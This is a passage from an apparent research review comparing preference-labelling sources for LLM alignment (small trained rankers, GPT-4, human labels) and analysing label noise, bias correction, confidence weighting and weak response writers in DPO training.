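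The small model's labels appear to be about as good as the human labels, but the evidence that they are better is weak. When Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, the small model's labels averaged 4.81 and the human labels 4.67, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The difference between the averages is 0.14, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.23. With only a sixteenth of the data labelled by people, or roughly 6,000 pairs, the small model's labels gave 4.31 and the human labels 4.37.

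One control shows that bad labels do lower the gold reward. Tao and Li randomly reversed human labels until 60.6% were unchanged, matching the small model's rate of agreement with the human labels. The policy trained on these labels scored only 3.91, so the small model's mistakes did much less harm than the same number of random ones.

They also had GPT-4 compare the two kinds of policy on 100 prompts, for five policies. The win rate was close to 50% each time. With 100 prompts the standard error is about 5 points, so this check could easily miss a real advantage of several points for either kind.

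### Did the small model beat GPT-4?

OPT-125M was a better labeller than GPT-4 in the paper's comparison of five sources of labels for a single policy, OPT-1.3B. The policy's gold reward was 4.91 with labels from Llama-3-8B, 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with OPT-1.3B, 4.63 with people and 4.52 with GPT-4.

GPT-4 received only a prompt, while the three smaller labellers had trained on human choices from HH-RLHF, so they could learn what these crowd workers liked, including how the workers weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. The paper presents the result as a task-specific model outperforming a prompted one.

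The size of OPT-125M's lead over GPT-4 (0.32) is also doubtful. Two other small labellers, trained in the same way, gave average gold rewards of 4.55 (GPT-Neo-125M) and 4.87 (Pythia-160M), so the choice between small models of similar size mattered as much as the choice between OPT-125M and GPT-4. With GPT-Neo-125M as the labeller, the lead over GPT-4 would have been only 0.03. The variance between data splits corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.35, slightly more than OPT-125M's lead.

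The claim about GPT-4 also relies on the gold reward model alone. The check with 100 prompts compared policies trained on the small model's labels with policies trained on human labels, and did not include any policy trained on GPT-4's labels.

The comparison between OPT-125M and Llama-3-8B is more informative because both received the same training. Llama-3-8B is 64 times as large but raised the gold reward by only 0.07. Size therefore seems to matter little for a labeller trained on human choices, at least when the policy is small and old by current standards. The evidence on GPT-4 supports only the narrower conclusion that a prompted GPT-4 and a small trained ranker produced about equally good policies.

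### A repeat with mixed results

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, repeated the experiment with OPT-125M and the newer Qwen2.5-0.5B as labellers. They trained each labeller on 30% of the data and used it to label the rest. They then measured how often a gold reward model scored the policy's response above the SFT model's, where 50% means that DPO made no improvement.

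On HH-RLHF, Tao and Li's method again did about as well as human labels. Averaged over four policy sizes, OPT scored 61.2% with the method and 59.9% with human labels, while Qwen scored 68.1% and 67.3%. On TL;DR, the method matched human labels for Qwen (58.7% against 58.1%) but did much worse for OPT (50.0% against 55.2%). The OPT policies gained nothing from DPO on the small model's labels, although Tao and Li had found those labels better than human ones at every policy size on the same dataset, with the same gold reward model.

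Results vary widely between policies. In Tao and Li's main setting, where OPT-125M labelled HH-RLHF for OPT-1.3B, the small model's labels lost by 4.8 points. With OPT-6.7B as the policy, they won by 6.7 points. Every figure comes from a single run.

A difference in the labelling step may explain part of the disagreement. Afzali and colleagues describe comparing the probabilities that the small model gives to the two responses, without dividing by the starting model's probabilities as Tao and Li did. Raw probabilities tend to favour short responses, because each additional word lowers a response's probability. OPT-125M's labels agreed with the human ones on only 52.1% of HH-RLHF pairs, compared with the 60.6% that Tao and Li reported. Policies trained on these labels still matched those trained on human labels on HH-RLHF, even though the labels were barely better than chance, which also raises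 doubts about how much the policies were learning from the human labels.

Afzali and colleagues improved the small labeller by training it as an ordinary reward model, which raised its accuracy on HH-RLHF to 63.8% and halved the training time. They also gave more weight in DPO to the pairs on which the labeller was more confident. With both changes, the average for OPT on TL;DR rose to 58.2%, higher than with human labels. How developers train a small labeller and use its labels can therefore determine whether the trained model loses anything.

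Their experiments also include a fairer comparison with GPT-4 than Tao and Li's paper does. They describe the reference labels in all their datasets as human, but UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. On that dataset, the small models learned from GPT-4's labels on 30% of the pairs and then labelled the rest. Across two policies (OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B) and three training methods (DPO and two variants of it), Tao and Li's labelling method averaged 69.4% and GPT-4's own labels 68.8%. A lab that can pay for some frontier labels may therefore be able to extend them cheaply, though neither policy is recent.

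A small experiment with human evaluators is less encouraging. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to label the data. Four people compared policies trained on the probe's labels with policies trained on the 50,000 original labels of HH-RLHF. With DPO, the Gemma 3 4B policy trained on the probe's labels won 21.7% of comparisons and lost 60.9%, and the Llama 3.2 3B policy won 20.9% and lost 65.1%.

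Against policies trained on random labels, the probe's Gemma policy won more often than it lost (42% to 28%), while its Llama policy won and lost equally often. The human evaluation covered only 250 pairs, or about 40 per comparison, but the losses to the original labels are too large to be explained by chance. These losses also depend on the training method. With IPO, a variant of DPO, the probe's labels beat the original ones in 76.2% of comparisons.

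### Better judge scores, worse policies

A labeller's accuracy on a standard benchmark is a poor guide to its value for training. The clearest example is a comparison by He and colleagues between Llama 3.1 70B, ranked 40th on RewardBench, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the reward model then ranked first. Each scored four responses per prompt, and the researchers used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on each labeller's pairs. The model trained on Llama's labels was better on every benchmark.

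He and colleagues suggest that a model which writes its score as text, as Llama does, captures the overall quality of a response better than a reward model that outputs a number directly. Another possibility is that the two labellers produced different training sets. Llama's whole-number scores often tie, and a tie yields no pair. A reward model's scores have many decimal places, so even two responses with almost equal scores yield a pair, and the label on that pair may be little better than a guess. Elsewhere in the study, pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 points produced better policies than pairs with a gap of 1, by 1.29 points on average. A coarse scorer may therefore help by leaving out pairs of nearly equal quality. RewardBench does not measure this advantage because every RewardBench pair has to have a winner.

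RewardBench also tests different comparisons from those in training. Its pairs usually have a clearly better response, whereas a training set may contain four competent answers to the same question, two of them written by the policy itself. Lambert and colleagues similarly note that in reinforcement learning, a reward model with a high benchmark score does not reliably produce a better policy. In EvoLM, too, the most accurate judges did not produce the best policies. Training on a high-scoring judge's labels can also give the policy habits that lower its score. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels from a simple rule based on model size.

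The judge's accuracy may still matter. Both judges in the AIR study were far better than chance, and the experiment did not measure the effect of making the same judge 10 points more accurate.

He and colleagues also compared two labellers of the same kind. They replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Qwen2.5 72B, which had scored 82.3 on RewardBench, and kept everything else the same. The resulting policies averaged 43.45 and 43.42 over five benchmarks, up from 34.03 before preference training. The averages are nearly equal because larger differences on individual benchmarks cancel out. Qwen's labels gave the better policy on ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests (37.2 against 33.8), while Llama's gave the better one on MT-Bench, which has a maximum score of 10 (7.20 against 6.81).

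The wording of the labelling prompt mattered much more than the choice between these two models. The best prompt asked for a score for one response at a time. The most elaborate prompt, which showed two responses together and required answers to a list of questions before scoring, lowered the policy's average by 3.1 points with Llama as the labeller and 2.6 with Qwen. Taking the most likely score also worked better than averaging five sampled scores, by 1.9 points. Switching from a frontier model to an open-weight one could therefore hurt the policy less than using a badly designed prompt.

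### Newer models and harder tasks

Little published work repeats these swaps with models from 2025 and 2026. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) finds a larger loss than Lambert and colleagues did, but its experiments date from 2024 and change more than the ranker. The method it studies runs in three rounds. In each round, the policy writes several responses to every prompt, and a labeller scores them along with a "gold" response from a stronger model. DPO then trains the policy on pairs of responses with a large enough gap in score.

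Training on GPT-4o's labels raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.7% to 45.3%. Labels from Llama 3.1 70B gave 62% of that gain, about 5 points less. For Mistral 7B, GPT-4o's labels raised the win rate from 6.8% to 18.4%, and labels from Mistral Large 2 gave 82% of that gain, about 2 points less. When the opponent was the older GPT-4, Llama kept only 45% of its gain with the weaker labeller, while Mistral lost none.

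The weaker labeller may not account for all of this loss. The policy writes new responses in each round, so different labels in the first round lead to different responses in the second. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the gold responses in the open-weight runs. In a separate test, leaving out the gold responses lowered performance by 6 to 10 points, more than Llama's entire loss. GPT-4o also judged the final comparisons, which may have favoured the policies trained on its own scores. The team ran each experiment once.

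Even so, the result may be closer to the Tülu 3 comparison than it looks. Tsai and colleagues report the loss as a share of the gain on a chat benchmark, where preference training has its largest effect. By the rough estimate above, Llama 3.1 70B's labels kept a little under 60% of the gain in Tülu 3, close to the 62% here. Neither figure is precise, but both suggest that replacing GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B could lose a substantial part of the gain from ranking, even when the overall average barely drops.

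*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses more recent judges, GPT-5 and its smaller versions GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. It studies online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new responses for the judge to label, so changing the judge also changes the training responses.

The evidence has a bigger gap on harder tasks. HH-RLHF, TL;DR and most of UltraFeedback consist of everyday requests. No experiment here tests what happens to a policy when the labeller has to work out which of two plausible answers is correct, which is where weak models lose the most accuracy. The nearly unchanged mathematics scores in the Tülu 3 comparison are only weak evidence that the judge doesn't matter for mathematics, because scores on mathematics and code also didn't improve when Lambert and colleagues added preference pairs aimed at those subjects. This suggests that their ranking stage could do little to improve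 performance on either subject.

The table below shows how the policy changes when the second labeller replaces the first. It includes the PaLM 2 experiment by Lee and colleagues.

| Study | Labellers | Policy | Measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and colleagues | GPT-4o → Llama 3.1 405B | Tülu 3 | Average of 12 benchmarks | 0.1 points |
| Lambert and colleagues | GPT-4o → Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 | Average of 12 benchmarks | 0.7 points |
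| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 L → PaLM 2 XS | PaLM 2 XS | Human preference over the SFT model | 3 points, not significant |
| Tao and Li | People → trained OPT-125M | OPT, 1.3B to 13B | Gold reward on HH-RLHF | None (gain of 0.20 to 0.46) |
| Tao and Li | Prompted GPT-4 → trained OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | Gold reward on HH-RLHF | None (gain of 0.32, within noise) |
| Tao and Li | Trained Llama-3-8B → trained OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | Gold reward on HH-RLHF | 0.07 |
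| Afzali and colleagues | People → OPT-125M, Tao and Li's method | OPT, 1.3B to 13B | How often the policy beats the SFT model | HH-RLHF: none (gain of 1.3 points); TL;DR: 5.2 points |
| Afzali and colleagues | People → Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tao and Li's method | Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 14B | How often the policy beats the SFT model | None (gains of 0.8 and 0.6 points) |
| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* | Original labels → activation probe | Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | Human comparison, DPO | Large: loses 61–65%, wins 21–22% |
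| He and colleagues | Skywork 27B → Llama 3.1 70B | Tülu 3 8B | Average over benchmarks | None (gain of 1.4 points) |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B → Qwen2.5 72B | Tülu 3 8B | Average of 5 benchmarks | 0.03 points |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o → Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4o | 38% of the gain; responses also changed |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o → Mistral Large 2 | Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4o | 18% of the gain; responses also changed |

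## Why can many wrong labels cost so little?

A policy learns from the average of many thousands of preference pairs, and random mistakes largely cancel out in an average. A labeller that is wrong on a third of the pairs can therefore still train a good policy if it labels enough of them. Systematic mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, do not cancel out, and the policy learns them more firmly as more labels from the same source are added.

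### The arithmetic of random mistakes

Count a label as +1 if it marks the better response as chosen and −1 if it marks the worse one. A labeller that is wrong on each pair with probability $e$ then gives an average label of

$$(1-e)(+1) + e(-1) = 1-2e$$

A perfect labeller averages 1 and a coin flip averages 0. While $e$ stays below one half, the average is positive, so training still pushes the policy towards better responses, only more weakly. More labels can make up for the weaker push. The random variation in an average of $n$ labels shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to $(1-2e)\sqrt{n}$. To keep that ratio constant as $e$ rises, the number of labels has to grow roughly as

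$$n \propto \frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

| Label accuracy | Remaining signal, $1-2e$ | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 25 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 100 |

The largest PaLM 2 labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, and the smallest on 62.7%. If every disagreement were a random mistake by the model, the remaining signal (2 × agreement − 1) would be 0.56 for the large model and 0.254 for the small one. The small model would then need (0.56 / 0.254)² ≈ 4.9 times as many labels for the same precision. It would be cheaper if each label cost less than a fifth as much, although the extra pairs would also need responses and training time.

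Some of those disagreements are the annotators' mistakes. If people and models err independently, human error shrinks both signals by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proved a version of this rule. Ordinary DPO on randomly flipped labels learns the right order but underestimates the margin. If people prefer a response 90% of the time and the labeller flips 22% of their choices, the data show a preference of only 72%. Their corrected loss for a pair is

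$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,L'}{1-2e}$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss with the label as given and $L'$ is the loss with the label reversed. At a flip rate of 40%, this comes to $3L - 2L'$. Averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on the correct labels. The proven limit on the policy's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, so the policy needs roughly the square of that factor in extra data.

The proof assumes that every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the responses contain, and that the developer knows this rate. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the starting model writes varied enough responses, and that the policy has a simpler mathematical form than a full language model. The rule only helps a developer who has more pairs to label.

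Careless labelling fits the assumption of random flips well. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) models a careless annotator as someone who guesses at random on some pairs and judges the others properly. Guessing on 40% of the pairs adds mistakes on about 20% of all pairs and leaves 60% of the signal. Labels from a language model fit the assumption less well, because the model has the same biases on every pair.

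### What happens when researchers add noise

Labels often disagree with the reference in practice. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published disagreement rates of 19–37% for crowd workers and 21–37% for reward models, then adds noise to test its effect on a policy.

Their 770-million-parameter policy wrote the responses itself, and an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. They corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels before training the policy with DPO. They then used the gold model to measure how often the trained policy beat the SFT model. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The policy still beat the SFT model more than half the time at 45% noise, but not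 when the labels were completely random.

The formula predicts this shape. Raising noise from 20% to 30% multiplies the number of labels needed by 2.25, while raising it from 35% to 45% multiplies that number by nine. With a fixed dataset, the policy can tolerate the first increase much more easily than the second.

The researchers compared three kinds of noise: uniform random flips, flips that were more likely when two responses had similar scores, and random errors added to each response's score. At the same overall rate, all three did about the same harm. The researchers concluded that the rate of noise matters more than its type. But none of the types they tested favoured a particular feature, such as length, so the conclusion doesn't cover a biased labeller.

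Discarding uncertain pairs helped with the two kinds of noise that depended on the scores, even when it removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with uniform flips, which are equally common among easy and hard pairs. The filter used the gold model's scores to identify uncertain pairs, and a developer who had those scores would not need the noisy labels.

Wrong labels can still do harm on an easy task. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 preference pairs and a sentiment classifier as the ground truth. With 40% of the labels flipped, DPO scored an average of 0.88 out of 1, against 0.99 with clean labels. Their loss function, which corrects for label noise, brought the score back to 0.99. Label smoothing, which treats each label as only probably right, did worse than plain DPO, scoring 0.83.

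Smoothing had the opposite effect in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, where an activation probe supplied the labels. Without smoothing, the smallest policy trained on the probe's labels lost 63% of comparisons with a policy trained on the original labels. Strong smoothing cut the losses to 33%, mostly by turning them into ties. This may be because DPO can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones, and wrong labels cancel out only if the policy learns what many pairs have in common.

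### Why 60% agreement can be better than it looks

The formula also helps explain why Tao and Li's policies did about as well when trained on a small model's labels as on human labels, although the two sets of labels agreed only 60.6% of the time. Policies trained on human labels did much worse when some of those labels were randomly reversed to bring agreement with the originals down to the same rate.

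Annotators on HH-RLHF agree with one another only about 63% of the time, according to *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*. If their mistakes are independent, each annotator is right on about 75% of pairs. A model that agrees with them on 60.6% of pairs would then be right on about 71%. Randomly reversing human labels until only 60.6% match the originals would leave about 55% correct, because it adds new mistakes to the existing ones.

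So the two sets of labels agreed equally often with the human labels, but the small model's were probably far more accurate. By the formula, it would take about 15 times as many pairs with reversed labels to carry the same information as the small model's labels. Each human label would be worth only about 1.5 of the small model's, a difference that is easy to miss with tens of thousands of pairs. The 71% estimate of the small model's accuracy may be too high, because the model had trained on human choices and could have learned the annotators' shared biases.

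### When mistakes follow a pattern

Suppose the better response is also the longer one in 60% of pairs. A labeller that always picks the longer response is then right 60% of the time. A labeller that recognises the better response every time but reports the opposite on a random 40% of pairs is equally accurate. Given a million pairs, the second labeller's random mistakes cancel out, and the policy learns what makes a response good. But the first labeller's labels train the policy to write longer answers, and adding more pairs strengthens that tendency.

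A simple approximation separates the two problems:

$$\text{error}^2 \approx b^2 + \frac{c}{(1-2e)^2\,n}$$

Here $b$ is the fixed gap between what the labeller rewards on average and what people want, and $c$ depends on the task. More labels shrink only the second term. Once that term is small, switching to a less biased labeller helps more than adding any number of labels.

Some patterns of wrong labels are less harmful. In simulations, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) concentrated the flipped labels along a feature unrelated to the true preference. When the features followed a symmetric bell curve, the model still learned the right direction, as it did with uniform flips, so the researchers had to use skewed features to measure how far the learned direction turned.

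The same simulations tested how well an algorithm could find wrong labels without help. It reversed between 27% and 85% of the flipped labels, more when the better response was more obvious, and 98–99% of its reversals were right. No method could undo flips on close calls, where a wrong label looks as plausible as a right one. Those flips should also do the least damage, because the two responses are almost equally good.

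Evidence suggests that real labellers' mistakes often follow a pattern. *DeDPO* (2026), a study of image generators, compared a vision-language model's choices with human ones and found that they differed systematically rather than randomly. It argues that correcting these differences requires some data on what people prefer.

The activation probe, trained on 500 labelled pairs, labelled 50,000 pairs from HH-RLHF with 57–62% accuracy against the original labels. Under DPO, those 50,000 labels were roughly as useful as 1,000 to 2,500 original ones. If the probe's mistakes had been random, and annotators agree 63% of the time, its labels should have been worth at least 14,000 original ones. That estimate is approximate, since annotators may disagree because of taste as well as error. The labels were probably worth less because the probe learned a single rule from its 500 examples, and any flaw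 in that rule recurs throughout the 50,000 labels.

Many tests of noise-resistant training leave out systematic labelling errors. For example, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) adds noise only by swapping each pair's responses with a preset probability. A method that passes such a test may still fail with a real labeller whose mistakes all lean the same way.

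### Correcting a large set of labels with a small one

A developer with some human labels can measure a labeller's bias and subtract it. Suppose a model picks the longer response in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label 2,000 of those pairs and pick the longer response in 55% of them, while the model picks it in 70%. The model's rate is 15 points higher than the human rate on this sample, so the developer can subtract 15 points from the model's rate on the whole set.

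Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this idea to the DPO loss instead of a single percentage. Their method trains the policy to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI-labelled}} \ell(\hat z)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human-labelled}} w\,\big[\ell(\hat z)-\ell(z)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss $\ell$ on $N$ pairs with the model's labels $\hat z$. The second term uses a smaller set of $n$ pairs that both people and the model have labelled. The difference between the loss under the model's labels and under the human labels $z$ estimates the bias. The weight $w$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the responses in the two sets.

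Simply mixing the human labels into the larger set would not achieve this. If people label a fifth of the data and a model labels the rest, the bias in the model's labels remains almost intact.

Ignoring errors in $w$, the researchers' upper bound on the policy's shortfall has one part that shrinks as $\sqrt{1/N}$ and another that shrinks as $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which the model and people disagree. Extra AI labels reduce only the first part. A better labeller reduces the second, so fewer human labels are needed. If one labeller disagrees with people on 22% of pairs and another on 37.3%, the second needs 1.7 times as many human labels to keep this part of the bound the same.

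Most of the experiments test random mistakes, despite the paper's title. Xia and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in each dataset at random and then restored the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. On summaries, the win rate against reference responses was 65.0% for DPO on these mixed labels, 78.8% for their method and 80.4% for DPO on fully correct labels. Their method closed about 90% of the gap between the two DPO results, and it did about as well on dialogue.

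A more realistic test used Qwen3-1.7B as the labeller and the larger Qwen3-30B in place of people. The two models agreed on 62.4% of dialogue pairs. Win rates were 72.3% with mixed labels, 79.1% with the correction and 83.7% with only the larger model's labels. The correction closed about 60% of the gap, less than it did with random flips. Qwen3-30B also judged the final responses, so the result shows that the method can recover that model's preferences, but not necessarily those of people.

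Neither baseline was trained only on the fifth of the data with reliable labels, so the results show that the correction beats naive mixing, but not how much the AI labels contributed. By the formula, 80,000 labels with 40% random flips carry about as much information as 3,200 correct ones, so most of the useful information in the random-flip experiments may have come from the reliable fifth.

### Using the labeller's own confidence

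A labeller can also indicate which of its labels are likely to be wrong. Afzali and colleagues call their way of using this confidence-weighted preference optimization. Their small reward model marks the higher-scoring response in each pair as chosen, and the pair's training loss is then multiplied by

$$C = 2\,\big[\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5\big]$$

where $s$ is the small model's score and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal scores give the pair a weight of 0. A lead of one point gives 0.46 and a lead of three gives 0.91.

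Under the Bradley-Terry model, $\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})$ is the small model's estimate of the probability that its label is right, which is $1-e$ for that pair. The weight therefore equals $1-2e$, the label's expected signal. When every label is about equally noisy, weighting labels in proportion to their signal gives the most precise average.

HH-RLHF has many pairs that deserve little weight. In one, both responses are "You're welcome," so the human label can only be arbitrary. The small model gave the pair a weight of 0.03.

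Bigger labellers were only slightly more accurate. Averaged over harmlessness, helpfulness and summaries, trained Qwen2.5 models agreed with human labels on 62.5% of pairs at 0.5 billion parameters, 63.9% at 1.5 billion, 64.5% at 3 billion and 65.7% at 7 billion. By the formula, one label from the largest model is worth about 1.6 labels from the smallest. At first, adding human labels improved accuracy more than adding parameters did. OPT-125M was 60.4% accurate when trained on 10% of the data and 64.8% accurate with 30%, after which its accuracy levelled off.

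Confidence made a larger difference. The researchers trained two policies, OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on HH-RLHF and on its two halves. The average win rate against the SFT model was about 64% when all the small labeller's labels counted equally, 68% when the policies trained on only the most confident 30%, and 72% when the labels were weighted by confidence. Higher accuracy may not be the only reason, because the two responses in a confident pair probably also differ more in quality.

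In the headline result, a small labeller trained on 20% of the human annotations produced a better policy than DPO on all of them, scoring 70.3% against 69.7% on HH-RLHF. A 0.6-point lead from a single run is best treated as a tie, especially since the results for human labels vary so much within the paper. Averaged over the same two policies and three datasets, the human-label results are 63% in one comparison and 68% in another. In the second comparison, a labeller trained on 30% of the annotations beat the full human set in seven of eight cases, but lost by 2 points with OPT-1.3B on the combined HH-RLHF data.

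The broader advantage looks more reliable. Across two other policies, three datasets and three training methods, confidence weighting averaged 69.1%, compared with 65.8% for the datasets' original labels on the same pairs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 70.6% and 66.3%. A small model trained on many thousands of the original labels can average out some of their individual mistakes, so it is less surprising that it can match them.

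Confidence weighting cannot remove a bias when the labeller is confident in its biased labels. If a small model favours longer answers, its scores will differ most where one answer is much longer, and those pairs will get the largest weights. Some of the small model's confident disagreements with people also look like errors. When a user asked how to tie balloons to a neighbour's dog so that it would float away, the small model preferred a reply that recommended "proper training and experience" before trying it, and this label got a weight of 0.91.

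## Does it matter more who writes the responses than who ranks them?

The writer usually matters more, although this depends on how the policy learns from the responses. In SFT, the policy imitates the writer, so a weak writer can make the policy worse. In preference training, the policy learns from the difference between two responses, and two small models can provide a useful difference even when neither is better than the policy. The choice of ranker then matters less, because one response is often clearly better. The main risk is that the two writers also differ in habits unrelated to quality, such as length and formatting.

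### Imitation passes on the writer's limits

Sharma and colleagues found that early open models seemed to gain from GPT-4's rankings mostly because a weaker model, GPT-3.5, had written their SFT data. Both models are now obsolete, but rankings can still look more useful than they are whenever the model that ranks responses is stronger than the one that wrote the SFT data.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues compared imitation and preference training on the same weak responses. From the UltraFeedback dataset, they removed all responses by models rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. The two models they trained, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, were rated 1103 and 1176. They trained each one either with SFT on the chosen responses or with DPO on the pairs of chosen and rejected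 responses. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Policy | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Imitating the chosen responses made both policies worse, and the stronger policy declined more. Training that contrasted the same responses with worse ones helped slightly. But GPT-4 had scored the responses in these pairs, so this experiment only shows that weak writers can be useful when the ranker is strong.

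### Learning from a difference

A second experiment used an artificial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. When asked to include bold sections, Llama 3.2 3B wrote 5.9 on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1, and in some answers almost every word became a heading. DPO on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, while DPO on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it close to the original 5.9, at 6.1.

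SFT raises the probability of the chosen response, so it pulled the policy towards three headings. DPO raises that probability relative to the rejected response's, so the policy learned to write more headings, and the pairs set no upper limit. Preference training can therefore take a policy beyond the best response in its data, and it can also exaggerate any other consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

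Raising general quality this way is harder than raising the number of headings. Geng and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B respond to 50,000 prompts, then trained it to prefer its own responses to those of Llama 3.2 3B, so the chosen responses were no better than what the policy already wrote. This training raised the policy's average score from 63.9 to 64.3, whereas SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7 and DPO with the pairs reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, although the drop after reversal suggests that the direction of the preference mattered.

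### Two small models in place of GPT-4o

In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced both the writers and the ranker in the Tülu 3 preference data. A pool of models that included Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had written the original responses, and GPT-4o had scored them at a cost of about $10,000. They kept the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and the same prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates. Qwen 2.5 3B wrote every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote every rejected one. The larger model's response always counted as better, so no model had to rank them. Writing the responses took about 6% of the original computation.

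They also tried two other pairs of small models. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen writer's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data (many strong writers, GPT-4o as ranker) | – | 63.0 |

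The best small pair and the Tülu 3 data are effectively tied. Following the Tülu 3 team, Geng and colleagues ran the best small pair with five random seeds and reported the highest score, 63.4. They did this only for their best setup, which may exaggerate its lead over the other two small pairs.

Qwen 2.5 3B is about as capable as the starting policy on average, but it scores higher on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, it scores 63.1 and the starting policy scores 31.2, so the policy's rise to 42.6 could come from learning from a model that is better at mathematics. IFEval, which tests exact instruction-following, gives clearer evidence that the policy learned from the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Qwen 2.5 3B scores 64.0 there, but the policy rose from 71.3 to 78.6. The effect appears even with the weakest pair, in which Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the chosen responses. That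 model scores 66.2 on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but the policy rose from 76.0 to 79.8.

The recipe also worked on another policy, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Training on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B raised its average score from 50.0 to 55.0. The OLMo 2 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised it to 54.8. These averages exclude safety, and data from the same two Qwen models made the Tülu policy easier to jailbreak.

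### How large the gap has to be

To find out what makes a good pair, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in every combination and built a dataset from each of the 21 pairs. The larger model in each pair wrote the chosen responses. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the quality gap for a pair was the difference between the two models' average scores.

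The trained policy generally improved as the quality gap grew, up to about 0.55 points, and then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, even though many writers produced its responses and GPT-4o ranked them. Its chosen responses averaged 4.44, compared with 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B, but both datasets had gaps above 0.55, which would explain why they trained equally good policies. The trend also fits He and colleagues' finding that pairs with larger score gaps work better.

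Two of the 21 pairings made the policy worse than before training. In both, Qwen 2.5 72B wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Responses from two strong models can therefore be worse training data than responses from two weak ones. During training, the policy's probability fell for both the chosen and the rejected responses. DPO allows this because its loss falls whenever the rejected response loses more probability than the chosen one. Geng and colleagues suggest that the policy was learning to avoid responses that were much better than its own.

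The quality of the model that writes the chosen responses still matters if it is low enough. Qwen 2.5 1.5B is 11.4 points weaker than the starting policy on average, and pairing its responses with the 0.5B model's helped less than expected from the quality gap between the two. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as capable as the policy, using a stronger one added little.

SFT, by contrast, helped only when the writer was stronger than the policy, and the gain grew with the writer's strength. Even SFT on responses from the 72B model helped less than training on the best preference dataset whose chosen responses came from the 3B model. That comparison somewhat favours preference training, because it uses the best preference dataset for each writer of chosen responses. The policy had also already been trained to imitate text by people and GPT-4o, which left less to gain from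 further imitation.

### GPT-4o against a rule about size

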